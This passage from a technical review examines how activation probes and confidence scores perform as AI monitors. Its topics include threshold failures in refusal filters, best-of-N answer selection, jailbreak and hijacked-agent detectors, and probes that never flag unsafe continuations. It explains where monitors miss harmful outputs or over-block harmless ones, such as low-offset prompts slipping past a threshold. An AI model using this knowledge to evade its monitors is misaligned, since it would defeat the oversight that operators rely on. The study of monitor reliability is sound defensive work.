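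Models with the same F1 can differ widely in how many pairs they get right. DeepHat-V1-7B, which its developers tuned for security work, and Grok-4.3 both had an F1 of 0.667, but Grok-4.3 got 25% of pairs right, while DeepHat-V1-7B flagged both functions in 99% of pairs and got only 0.5% right. Across seven models and six benchmarks, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both functions, but only 0.16 with how often it got a pair right.

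For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But all but four of the 68 gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than they would have if the verdicts were independent. Qwen3-coder, for example, flagged 48% of functions, so independent verdicts would flag both in 23% of pairs and clear both in 27%. It flagged both in 41% and cleared both in 45%. The verdicts depended mostly on the code that the two functions share rather than on the patch, much as a prompt offset depends on what all responses to a prompt have in common.

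### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested both pair ranking and a fixed threshold, using the same score on the same new items. The items were requests to a model, not its outputs. For instance, a filter should block a request for help deploying malware but allow a request for help analysing the same malware during an authorized investigation.

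For each of five models, Schwarz computed the average activations for 100 harmful requests and for 100 ordinary instructions, and used the difference between the two averages as the scoring direction. Schwarz set each model's threshold so that 95% of another 100 harmful requests would score above it. Schwarz first checked the scores on 320 new harmful requests and 250 harmless XSTest requests that deliberately contain alarming words. AUROC was at least 0.996 in every model, and no threshold blocked more than three of the 250 harmless requests.

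The main test used 70 pairs of requests. Each pair matched a harmful request with a request for legitimate work on the same topic and in a similar form. A language model drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand. The directions and thresholds were unchanged.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Paired win-rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Balanced error, new threshold |
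|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 83% | 100% | 99% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 89% | 99% | 99% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 93% | 94% | 81% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 93% | 100% | 97% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 93% | 94% | 69% | 23% |

With Llama, the harmful request outscored its harmless partner in 58 of 70 pairs, but the filter also blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Much of this failure comes from an upward shift in scores. In all five models, harmless requests about dangerous topics scored well above the harmless requests in XSTest, so most of them exceeded the threshold.

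The last column shows how much a better threshold helps. Schwarz kept the scores unchanged, chose a new threshold on four-fifths of the matched pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every pair had been tested. Balanced error is the average of the share of harmful requests that the filter misses and the share of harmless requests that it blocks. A filter that blocks everything has a balanced error of 50%. The original thresholds had balanced errors of 37% to 50%, and the new ones reduced this to 23% to 33%. Even thresholds chosen for these requests made many mistakes, because harmful requests on some topics scored lower than harmless requests on others.

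In another check, Schwarz shuffled the harmless requests within each of the ten request categories, so that most harmful requests got a partner on a different topic. Llama's win-rate dropped from 83% to 71%, close to the 0.701 it scored when every harmful request was compared with every harmless one. The drop was 5 to 13 points across the five models, though for Qwen 2.5 32B it was at the edge of statistical significance. Most of the offset thus seems to come from the individual topic or wording, and a separate threshold for each broad category would probably not remove much of it.

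The activations do contain the missing distinction. For three of the models, Schwarz trained new classifiers on the matched pairs. On held-out pairs, their AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995 and their balanced error was 4% to 11%. Without retraining, the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets, of 120 and 217 matched pairs. The matched labels may not account for the entire gain, because the new classifiers also used the last token of each request in the model's chat format, whereas the original scores used the maximum over all tokens and no chat format.

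### A direction that separates two models but raises no alarm

Some monitors aim to catch an agent's harmful action before the agent takes it. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether internal signals can support this. One signal was a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the same model before fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 1.000.

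The same direction flagged nothing when used as a monitor. The researchers audited 143 contexts just before the model's turn, and the score never crossed the threshold. In another test, they supplied the opening of an unsafe reply, and the score stayed below the threshold in all 342 cases where the model continued it.

This failure differs from the others because the AUROC of 1.000 measures how well the signal separates one model from another, not good outputs from bad ones. There was therefore little reason to expect a useful alarm. We also can't tell from the absence of alarms whether unsafe cases scored higher than safe ones while staying below the threshold. The result shows that a signal can perfectly separate the two groups used to build it and still fail to flag the outputs a monitor has to catch.

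A second test by Fomin and colleagues is more relevant to the problem of offsets. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified the domain of a prompt with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best probe for predicting the model's future behaviour reached only 0.801. Its accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher than always predicting the more common outcome. When the researchers trained probes on one domain and tested them on another, five of six combinations showed no gain.

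### How far each result goes

| Study | Paired win-rate | Test on single items |
|---|---|---|
| Wiryadi | 61–67% on unseen weaknesses | 72–77% accuracy, on familiar weaknesses only |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk | 81–82% | None for the probe |
| Melo and colleagues | 87–88% | AUROC of at most 0.648, with a different method |
| Schwarz | 83–93% | 69–99% of harmless requests blocked, or 23–33% balanced error with new thresholds |
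| Fomin and colleagues | No paired outputs | No alarm in 342 unsafe continuations |

Schwarz's experiment is the only direct demonstration that one score can keep its ranking ability on new items while its threshold fails. Only three of the five models met all the criteria Schwarz had set in advance for a clear case of this failure. The two Qwen models did not, mainly because their balanced error could plausibly have been below the required minimum of 20%.

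The requests were also deliberately difficult and artificial, so the share of harmless requests blocked is weak evidence of a filter's error rate on ordinary traffic. An AI judge agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels, but it judged the two requests in a pair to have the same form in only 72% of its assessments. Some pairs may therefore differ in more than the action requested.

### Could surface cues explain the results?

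A probe may respond to vocabulary instead of the property it is meant to detect. Schwarz tested this by training classifiers on word and character counts from the same broad data. These classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test, nearly as high as the activation scores, so wording alone can produce an excellent result on that test. On the matched pairs, they fell to 0.535 and 0.567. The activation scores stayed between 0.701 and 0.860 on those pairs, so they must have captured something more than wording, but not enough for a reliable threshold.

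Wording also helps distinguish the requests in the matched pairs. A word-count classifier trained on matched labels reached an AUROC of 0.955 and a balanced error of 12%. The classifiers on activations had lower balanced errors, from 4% to 11%, but in a separate analysis Schwarz found no improvement from adding activation-based predictions to text-based ones. So the success of matched-label training doesn't prove that the activations encode harmful intent rather than wording, because the classifiers may have learned how a language model and one reviewer tend to phrase harmful requests.

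Training on data in which alarming words appear in both classes removes the simplest shortcut, which is to detect those words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this with XSTest, which contrasts questions such as how to kill a Python process with questions such as how to kill a person. On XSTest, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. That is well below the 69% to 99% in Schwarz's test, which used different prompts, but still too high for a filter.

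In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave detectors a rule, such as deleting personal data within ninety days, and a case, and changed the fact that decides whether the case violates the rule. When they deleted the rule or replaced it with another, the detectors' accuracy stayed the same. The detectors had apparently learned what violations usually look like, without applying the rule to the case.

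Their activation score also did no better than word counts when they held out each of eleven datasets in turn, with both averaging an AUROC of 0.728. But on the main compliance dataset, from which the researchers had removed text that gave away the outcome, activations scored 0.783 and word counts 0.523. A fixed threshold did not transfer to new domains, where it produced false positive rates of 77% to 94%.

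Surface cues explain less of the results on code. Cichoń and Dmitruk's word-count baseline ordered 73% of all pairs correctly, while the probes ordered 81% to 82% correctly. Wiryadi compared the probes only with prompts, so a text-only classifier might have matched the probes' 61% to 67%.

### Could it be length?

Security fixes often add code, such as a check that an index lies within an array. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's data, the fixed function is the longer one in 87.5% of pairs. Always calling the shorter function vulnerable would therefore get at least 87.5% of pairs right (they also report 91% for this rule), more than any probe they tested.

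The probes use something besides length. Among the 564 pairs whose two functions differ in length by less than 5%, the median probe across 67 models ordered 78% correctly, compared with 64% for word counts and 50% for a rule based on length.

The probes appear to rely on code that a patch adds. In the 125 pairs where the fix made the function shorter, the median probe was right only 55% of the time. A probe that has learned to detect added checks can rank many fixes correctly, but it can't determine from a single function which checks should have been there. For example, a function with three bounds checks may still need a fourth, while another may need none.

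Length could also explain some of the ranking that Melo and colleagues found. They ranked 87% to 88% of pairs correctly, which is almost the same share that a length rule orders correctly in Cichoń and Dmitruk's data, also mostly security fixes in C and C++. The match may be a coincidence, because the collections differ. But if length explained the ranking, the low AUROC on single functions would be unsurprising, since functions differ far more in length from one another than from their own fixes.

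### Is the signal just weak?

In the offset model, a paired win-rate of 64%, the middle of Wiryadi's range, corresponds to only 60% accuracy on single functions even when every offset is zero. So if someone tested Wiryadi's probes at a threshold on the unseen weaknesses and they did poorly, that alone would not be evidence of offsets.

By the same calculation, the paired win-rates of 83% to 93% in Schwarz's experiment would mean balanced errors of 15% to 25% without offsets between topics. The measured errors after choosing new thresholds were 23% to 33%. A limited signal therefore accounts for roughly half to three-quarters of the remaining error in each model, and differences between topics account for the rest. The exact shares are uncertain because the calculation assumes normally distributed scores with equal spreads.

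Under the offset model, differences between functions explain much more of the results from Melo and colleagues. Without offsets, AUROC would equal the paired win-rate, about 0.875 instead of 0.648. To produce that gap, the spread of offsets would have to be nearly three times the noise within a pair. However, some of the gap may come from the change of method.

Weak ranking can't explain one of Schwarz's results. Schwarz fitted a more elaborate score, which accounts for how activations vary together, to about 3,000 labelled requests from 43 categories. The score ordered all 70 matched pairs correctly in each of three models. Schwarz then set its threshold on separate requests from the same collection, where it blocked one of 479 harmless requests. On the matched pairs, the same threshold blocked 11 to 18 of the 70 harmless requests, or 16% to 26%.

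On the set of 217 pairs, the threshold now blocked only 5% to 7% of harmless requests but missed 15% to 19% of harmful ones, compared with 3% to 6% on the first set. An operator who had raised the threshold to reduce false alarms on the first set would have missed even more harmful requests on the second.

### Is the training data to blame?

The broad training data in Schwarz's experiment made the task too easy. The harmful requests concerned dangerous topics and the harmless ones were everyday instructions, so a direction that detected the topic could separate them. Fitting other classifiers to the same data did not solve the problem. At their own thresholds, logistic regression and two nonlinear methods blocked at most 21% of the harmless matched requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

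Better data helped a great deal. The score fitted to 43 categories had balanced errors of 7% to 9% when Schwarz chose its threshold on matched pairs. However, it also used a different representation of the activations, and Schwarz selected it after seeing how well it ranked those pairs. This result and those of the classifiers trained on matched labels suggest that much of the failure came from what the original directions had learned. Even if one score can only rank one model's requests, another score from the same activations might not have that limit.

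Matched labels are not always enough, however. Melo and colleagues trained their probe on vulnerable functions and their fixes, the closest equivalent to matched requests, but its AUROC was at most 0.648. Poor labels may be partly responsible. Croft and colleagues, cited by Cichoń and Dmitruk, found that 20% to 71% of the labels in vulnerability datasets were inaccurate. But wrong labels would also lower the ranking results, so they can't easily explain why single functions were so much harder than pairs.

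Unlike a self-contained request, a function may also be impossible to judge on its own. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a manual inspection by Risse and colleagues, which found that many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. A function that doesn't check an array index is safe if every caller checks it first, but dangerous if one caller doesn't. A probe can still learn that the version with the check is usually safer. But when safety depends on the callers, no threshold on a score computed from the function alone can give the right answer in both cases.

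## Choosing among several answers to one prompt

A language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same prompt differently each time. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to one prompt, a monitor scores each of them, and the developer keeps the answer with the best score. Most of the signals in this section are high for answers that are probably correct, so the best score is the highest one. If high scores instead mean suspicion, the best score is the lowest one.

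The prompt offset shifts all N scores equally, so it doesn't affect which answer is chosen. Best-of-N therefore works with a purely relative signal, as long as the score reflects differences between answers to the same prompt.

With two independent answers, it is easy to work out how much that information is worth. Let p be the chance that a single answer to the prompt is right, and A the within-prompt AUROC. Both answers are right with probability p². Exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p), and the score then picks it with probability A. So

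chance of a right pick from two = p² + 2p(1 − p) · A

gain over a single answer = p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

On a prompt that the model gets right half the time, an A of 0.92 raises the success rate from 50% to 71%, close to the 75% that an A of 1 would give. An A of 0.58 raises it to 54%, and an A of 0.5 leaves it at 50%. On a prompt that the model gets right 95% of the time, even an A of 0.92 adds only 4 points, because the monitor rarely has both a right and a wrong answer to choose between.

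### Signals that recognize the question but not the answer

In the earlier example of an agent with two programming tasks, a score that depended only on the task had a pooled AUROC of 0.9 but 0.5 within each task. Zhou and colleagues get the same figures from two questions with ten answers each, where nine answers to the first question and one answer to the second are right. A developer who used such a score for best-of-10 would be choosing an answer at random. The chosen answer would be right 90% of the time on the first question and 10% on the second, the same as if the developer had generated only one answer.

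The certainty measures they tested on real models are less extreme but have the same weakness. One is the logit gap, the difference in log-probability between the most likely next token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the answer. They tested it on five open models with competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. A right answer had a larger gap than a wrong one 80.1% of the time when the two came from different questions, but only 58.3% of the time when they came from the same question. About 99% of the right–wrong pairs involved different questions, so the pooled AUROC of 0.799 barely reflected the lower same-question figure.

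Results also depended on the model and on the formula used to compute the score. Averaged over questions, the within-question AUROC of the logit gap ranged from 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.674 for Qwen3-8B. Negative entropy and the logarithm of the highest probability scored 0.51 or below for four of the five models. Two scores computed from the same token probabilities can therefore differ in whether they help with selection.

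Part of the contrast comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which are easy to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues also measured how well a question's average logit gap predicts the model's success rate on it. When they kept only questions with both right and wrong answers, the score fell from 0.740 to 0.666 (0.5 is chance) and was no longer reliably higher than the within-question AUROC of 0.615. The within-question AUROC already covered only those questions, so the weak ranking of answers to the same question remains.

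Some probes do even worse at ranking answers to the same question. In 2025, David reported an AUROC of 0.84 for predicting from a reasoning model's first few tokens whether it would solve a problem. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* reconstructed that probe using public data, with 128 mathematics problems and 256 attempts at each. After four tokens, its AUROC pooled across problems was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496. The within-problem AUROC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, from 4 to 512 tokens.

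Differences in problem difficulty alone could have produced the pooled figure. On the same data, scoring each attempt only by the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem gave a pooled AUROC of 0.981. A further test in the paper used new problems and a procedure fixed in advance. Adding fifteen internal measurements from the first 512 tokens to basic facts about the question raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, but the uncertainty range for the change ran from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.17. The test found no clear benefit but was too small to rule out a moderate one.

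The paper's probe on prompt-centred activations found a weak signal. Its within-problem AUROC was at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 after 32, and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. When a separate probe was fitted to each problem, most of the signal came from three problems on which the model rarely failed. In two of the three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning first.

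The first few tokens may be the least useful for choosing among answers. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty near the start of an answer barely separated right from wrong answers to the same question, and that the signal grew stronger towards the end. Averaging the logit gap over only the tokens of the final answer gave a within-question AUROC of 0.633. Best-of-N can use these late tokens because the monitor scores finished answers.

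Signals read from finished answers can still be weak, however. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then judge them, and compared several ways of predicting from the judging model's internals whether a program would pass its tests. When they trained the predictors on one programming language and tested them on another, pooled AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81, but within-problem AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.64. Trained predictors reached a higher within-problem AUROC, 0.69 to 0.78, only for gpt-oss-20b on the language they were trained on. Campos and colleagues conclude that the predictors are more useful for finding problems whose programs need testing than for choosing among programs for one problem.

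### Signals that do separate answers

Detectors of hallucinations (fluent but false answers) show that the loss is not inevitable. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) compares its detector, LOTUS, with two earlier ones that also read activations. The table gives their AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and TyDiQA-GP, which supplies a passage containing the answer to each question.

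| Detector | TruthfulQA, pooled | TruthfulQA, within question | TyDiQA-GP, pooled | TyDiQA-GP, within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.775 | 0.678 | 0.799 | 0.827 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.854 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.819 |
| LOTUS | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.881 |

On TruthfulQA, every detector's AUROC was lower within questions, and HARP's fell the most. On TyDiQA-GP, AUROC barely fell. Perhaps the supplied passage makes the questions more similar in difficulty, so a detector gains less by recognizing them. Sharma and colleagues labelled answers by their textual similarity to reference answers, so some of the within-question signal may reflect phrasing rather than truth. The within-question test excluded methods that measure how much the answers disagree, because those methods give every answer to a question the same score.

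A model's internal state can also carry a within-problem signal for code. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion language models, which write by filling in a masked text over several passes. When they compared programs that passed and failed the tests for the same problem, their probes reached AUROCs between about 0.68 and 0.82. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best layer using the same data. To check that the probes were not just detecting coding style, they broke working programs with small changes, such as replacing "<" with "<=". The probe for one model, DiffuCoder, still separated the working and broken versions with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two test sets.

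But the probes had no clear advantage over the models' own confidence. For DiffuCoder, Miglani and colleagues report a within-problem AUROC of 0.842 for the probe and 0.838 for a measure based on token entropy, though the comparison included only 19 problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token after another, confidence scored slightly higher than the probe (0.703 versus 0.677).

In other cases, the same information is in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a model that runs its layers four times for each token. The model answered synthetic logic questions, and a probe read its activations over the first 48 tokens, before it had stated an answer. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question. A classifier that counts words in the same 48 tokens did so in 75%.

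The probe seems to have picked up on how early each answer states its conclusion. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion first. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* reports a similar pattern of short failed attempts. In both cases, a developer might learn as much by noting how early the model commits to an answer. On grade-school mathematics, Kirin's probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly, consistent with guessing.

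### What happened when researchers let the score choose

Kirin also used a probe to choose among finished answers. The model wrote four answers to each logic question, and 39 held-out questions had both right and wrong answers. The probe picked a right answer on 34 of them, compared with about 23 expected from random choice. But a selector that used only surface features, such as length and whether the answer had a final-answer line, picked a right answer on 35.

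The reason was that 34 of the 39 sets included an answer with no readable conclusion, often because the model had run out of tokens. In 26 of those sets, avoiding the unreadable answer guaranteed a right pick. Kirin then resampled until every question had four readable answers. On the 32 questions that still had both right and wrong answers, the probe was right 27 times, the surface features 24 times, and random choice would have been right about 21 times. The probe's lead of three questions over the surface features is too small to be conclusive.

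A second type of probe from the same study shows that a probe that ranks one set of answers well may rank another poorly. Kirin trained it on the difference in activations between two candidate answers, which removes any prompt offset from the training. On answers from public datasets, it chose one of the best candidates in about 63% of groups, against 28% by chance. However, many of the wrong candidates in the coding and mathematics data were deliberately corrupted versions of right answers. Kirin also used probes of this type to predict which of the model's own answers were correct. Their AUROCs were 0.35 to 0.48, at or below chance, but this test covered only 16 questions.

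A probe can have an excellent AUROC and still choose poorly among answers. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a worked solution to a mathematics problem would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, it reached an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 new problems. They then used such probes to choose among 3, 8 or 12 solutions. The last column gives the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution was right.

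| Model | Solutions sampled | Random choice | Probe | Majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 59% | 58% | 63% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 60% | 63% | 67% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12 | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 71% | 71% | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 70% | 73% | 76% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |

The probe's picks were between 2 points worse and 6 points better than random ones. Majority voting, which takes the answer most of the solutions agree on, was at least as good in every row and 13 points better in one.

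Yuan and colleagues group this result with failed attempts to correct the model by changing its activations, and conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But that distinction doesn't explain why reranking failed. When reranking, a probe only has to choose among finished solutions, so a diagnostic signal should be enough.

A better explanation, based on their own check on difficulty, is that much of what the probe learned was probably about which problems the model fails. When they compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the average probe scores differed by 0.55 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B. If the scores are roughly normal, the formula for within-prompt AUROC gives about 0.65 and 0.67. An AUROC of 0.953 would require a difference of nearly 2.4 standard deviations.

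Majority voting has the advantage of using information that no single answer contains. If a model's mistakes vary, its right answers match one another while its wrong answers differ. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared voting with a probe, using 32 answers per question on four sets of factual questions. For a Qwen model, the probe was slightly ahead on TriviaQA (77.8% to 77.1%) and EntityQ (31.5% to 30.6%). Voting was ahead on NQ-Open (49.2% to 45.8%) and, barely, on SimpleQA (7.7% to 7.4%). But voting needs answers that match. Two safe programs for the same task rarely have identical text, so a developer choosing among programs or essays often can't use voting without first running the programs or grouping the answers by meaning.

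A developer can also combine the two methods by giving some votes more weight. Zhou and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question, ranked them by the logit gap over their last 500 tokens, and weighted each answer's vote by its rank. Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.7%. Four of the five models improved, by 0.1 to 2.3 points.

How the scores are used matters as much as their quality. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five answers give the same wrong result with a certainty of 1 each, while the only right answer has a certainty of 2. The scores rank the right answer first, but the wrong result wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2. Best-of-5 would have picked the right answer.

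### Gains on tool calls and free text

Reranking helped more clearly in a narrow task with a probe trained for it. AI agents call software tools, and each call has parameters to fill in, such as a server's identifier. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict, just before the model writes a parameter's value, whether that value will be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.986 on data like its training data, compared with 0.914 for token probabilities.

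They then had the model write several versions of each call and used the probe's scores to assemble the final one. On the tasks with the most deeply nested parameters, this raised the share of fully correct calls by an average of 4.2 percentage points for models without task-specific training and 4.6 points for models with it. The gains were smaller elsewhere. For Qwen3-8B after training, the method added 4.4 points on the researchers' own benchmark but at most 1.0 on each of six others.

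Offsets can return inside a single prompt, as their selection rules show. The simplest rule gives each call the average of its parameters' scores. Suppose a correct call has two parameters that score 0.9 and 0.7, for an average of 0.8. An incorrect call has the same two values plus an unnecessary third parameter that scores 0.95. Its average is 0.85, so the rule selects it. Differences between parameters still affect the comparison after the prompt's shared offset cancels, because the two calls fill in different parameters.

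Yu and colleagues' two other kinds of rule avoid this problem. One compares only values proposed for the same parameter and keeps the best value for each parameter, which gained 7.5 points with an untrained Qwen3-14B. The other starts from the model's default call and decides which parameters to drop. They used training data to choose the rule for each benchmark. Some of the rules also use the number of versions of the call that include a parameter, so the probe may not account for all of the improvement. Yu and colleagues warn that the probe loses accuracy when the dataset, the model or the sampling temperature changes.

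For essays and other free text, developers often ask a second model to rate each answer. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found that written ratings are too coarse for choosing among answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred answer higher in 50% of pairs and rated both answers the same in about 42%.

Internal signals from the same rating models break most of these ties. One method averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.4. Another method asks the model whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Girrbach and colleagues found that, for models that could follow the prompts, both methods matched or beat written ratings on a 10-point scale at choosing between two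 answers, by up to 5 points on average. But the probability of "yes" was usually close to 0 or 1 and correlated much less well with people's ratings of single answers, which makes it a poor measure of how good an answer is.

### The winner can still be wrong

Best-of-N always returns an answer, even when every answer is bad. If a model writes eight versions of a login form and all eight let attackers in, the monitor still picks the one that looks least suspicious.

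This happens often on hard material. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and for 12% of the problems none was right. For 17% of Kirin's hardest logic questions, none of the six answers was right. On SimpleQA, the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* picked the answer it scored highest out of 32, and its picks were right only 7.4% of the time.

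To know whether to trust a winner, a developer therefore has to test calibration on winners alone. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does this by taking the selected answer to each question, grouping these answers by confidence, and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that are correct. Calibration over all answers can't replace this test, because the developer chose the winners for their high scores. A threshold on the winner's score also has to account for N, because generating more answers raises the chance that a wrong one passes.

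### Larger N and errors in the score

With more answers to choose from, the set is likelier to include a right one, but it is also likelier to include a wrong one that the score overrates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a simple case, in which the monitor accepts or rejects each answer and the developer submits a random accepted one. Say that a model's answers to a prompt are right with probability p, and that the monitor accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. Then any one answer is accepted with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), and

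chance of submitting a right answer = (tp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the monitor accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and a monitor accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Two-thirds of the answers the monitor accepts are then right, so the developer can't expect to submit a right answer more than two-thirds of the time, however large N is. With five answers, the developer submits a right one 34% of the time, close to the 38% expected if the monitor never accepted a wrong answer. With 50 answers, the figures are 67% and 99%.

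Choosing the highest-scoring answer can work better or much worse than choosing a random accepted answer, depending on which answers have the highest scores. The next table applies the normal model of scores to a prompt that the AI gets right half the time. Within-prompt AUROC is 0.70 throughout. In the middle column, the scores of right and wrong answers have the same spread. In the last column, wrong answers have a lower average score but twice the spread.

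| Answers sampled | Winner right, equal spreads | Winner right, wrong answers twice as spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 76% | 51% |
| 100 | 87% | 14% |

With two answers, only the AUROC matters, so the columns agree. With 100, the winner comes from the extreme top of the score range. If a few wrong answers get very high scores, perhaps because the probe learned to associate their format with correctness, they will win almost every time. They barely change the AUROC, because it counts all right–wrong pairs equally. In a related analysis of sampling methods, *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that how far a method falls short of the best possible result depends on the monitor's whole ROC curve and on how well the model's samples cover the good answers.

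The best-known measurements of this effect come from reward models. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes how Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that best-of-N over-optimizes an imperfect reward as N grows, so the developer increasingly selects for the reward model's mistakes. It argues that selection can also damage calibration, even when the monitor's scores contain no noise.

The evidence so far shows that accuracy with internal signals levels off rather than falling as the number of answers grows. On TriviaQA, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports that the probe's picks were right 77.8% of the time with both 16 and 32 answers, while the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 86.0% to 87.9%. The gap between the two figures grew from 2.4 points with two answers to 10.1 points with 32. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, going from 8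 to 12 solutions lowered the probe's accuracy by 1 point for one model and 3 for the other, which could easily be due to chance.

A plateau like this doesn't show that the probe is increasingly selecting wrong answers with high scores, because the extra right answers may come from hard questions, where they are rare and difficult for the probe to pick out from many wrong ones. The decline in the last column of the table above is obvious by 100 answers, but none of these trials went beyond 32. A developer who plans to sample hundreds of answers would have to measure accuracy with that many, because results at 8 or 16 can look the same whether or not the score's largest errors are harmless.

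## Refusing or blocking a single output

A monitor that blocks outputs has to judge each one immediately and on its own, because a user is waiting for the answer or an agent is about to run the command. Ranking outputs, as best-of-N does, isn't enough, because the least suspicious of eight login forms may still be unsafe to release. The monitor has to compare each score with a threshold, so a score of 0.6 must mean roughly the same thing for a new login form as it did for the data used to set that threshold.

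Prompt offsets concentrate the errors on particular users. In the earlier worked example, the monitor flagged 95% of acceptable responses to a prompt with an offset of 9. A user who sends that prompt gets refused almost every time, even on retries, because each new response has the same offset. An attacker whose prompt has a low offset gets through just as reliably.

### When bad outputs are rare

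Suppose a model writes one million outputs, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor catches 90 of the bad outputs. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 acceptable ones, about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged outputs is bad.

In general, if π is the share of outputs that are bad,

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

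Catching all 100 bad outputs instead of 90 would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more.

| False positive rate | Bad outputs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The performance in the last row is very hard to reach. In the normal model without offsets, the average scores of bad and acceptable outputs would have to be five standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.9998.

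Precision depends heavily on the assumed share of bad cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical actions before a model takes them, assumes 8%, based on the rate of malicious user queries. At that share, the monitor with a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 89%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports measured results for rarer cases, including a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. It would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of agent runs were attacks, and its precision would fall to 0.4% if only 0.1% were.

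In the same study, several detectors flagged harmless runs more often when those runs were designed to be difficult. A monitor's false positive rate can therefore change with the mix of acceptable cases.

### Thresholds from curated prompts

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether jailbreak detectors keep a 5% false positive rate when moved from curated prompts to real users' prompts. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The tests covered twelve families of attack and four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. These detectors score the prompt instead of the output, but like output monitors, they have to allow or block one item at a time.

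One of the four detectors is a linear probe trained on the model's activations for 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. MTK uses the same 1,600 prompts as references. At each layer, it finds the references closest to a new prompt and checks whether the pattern of harmless and harmful neighbours is unusual. GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, and HiddenDetect looks for activations related to refusal.

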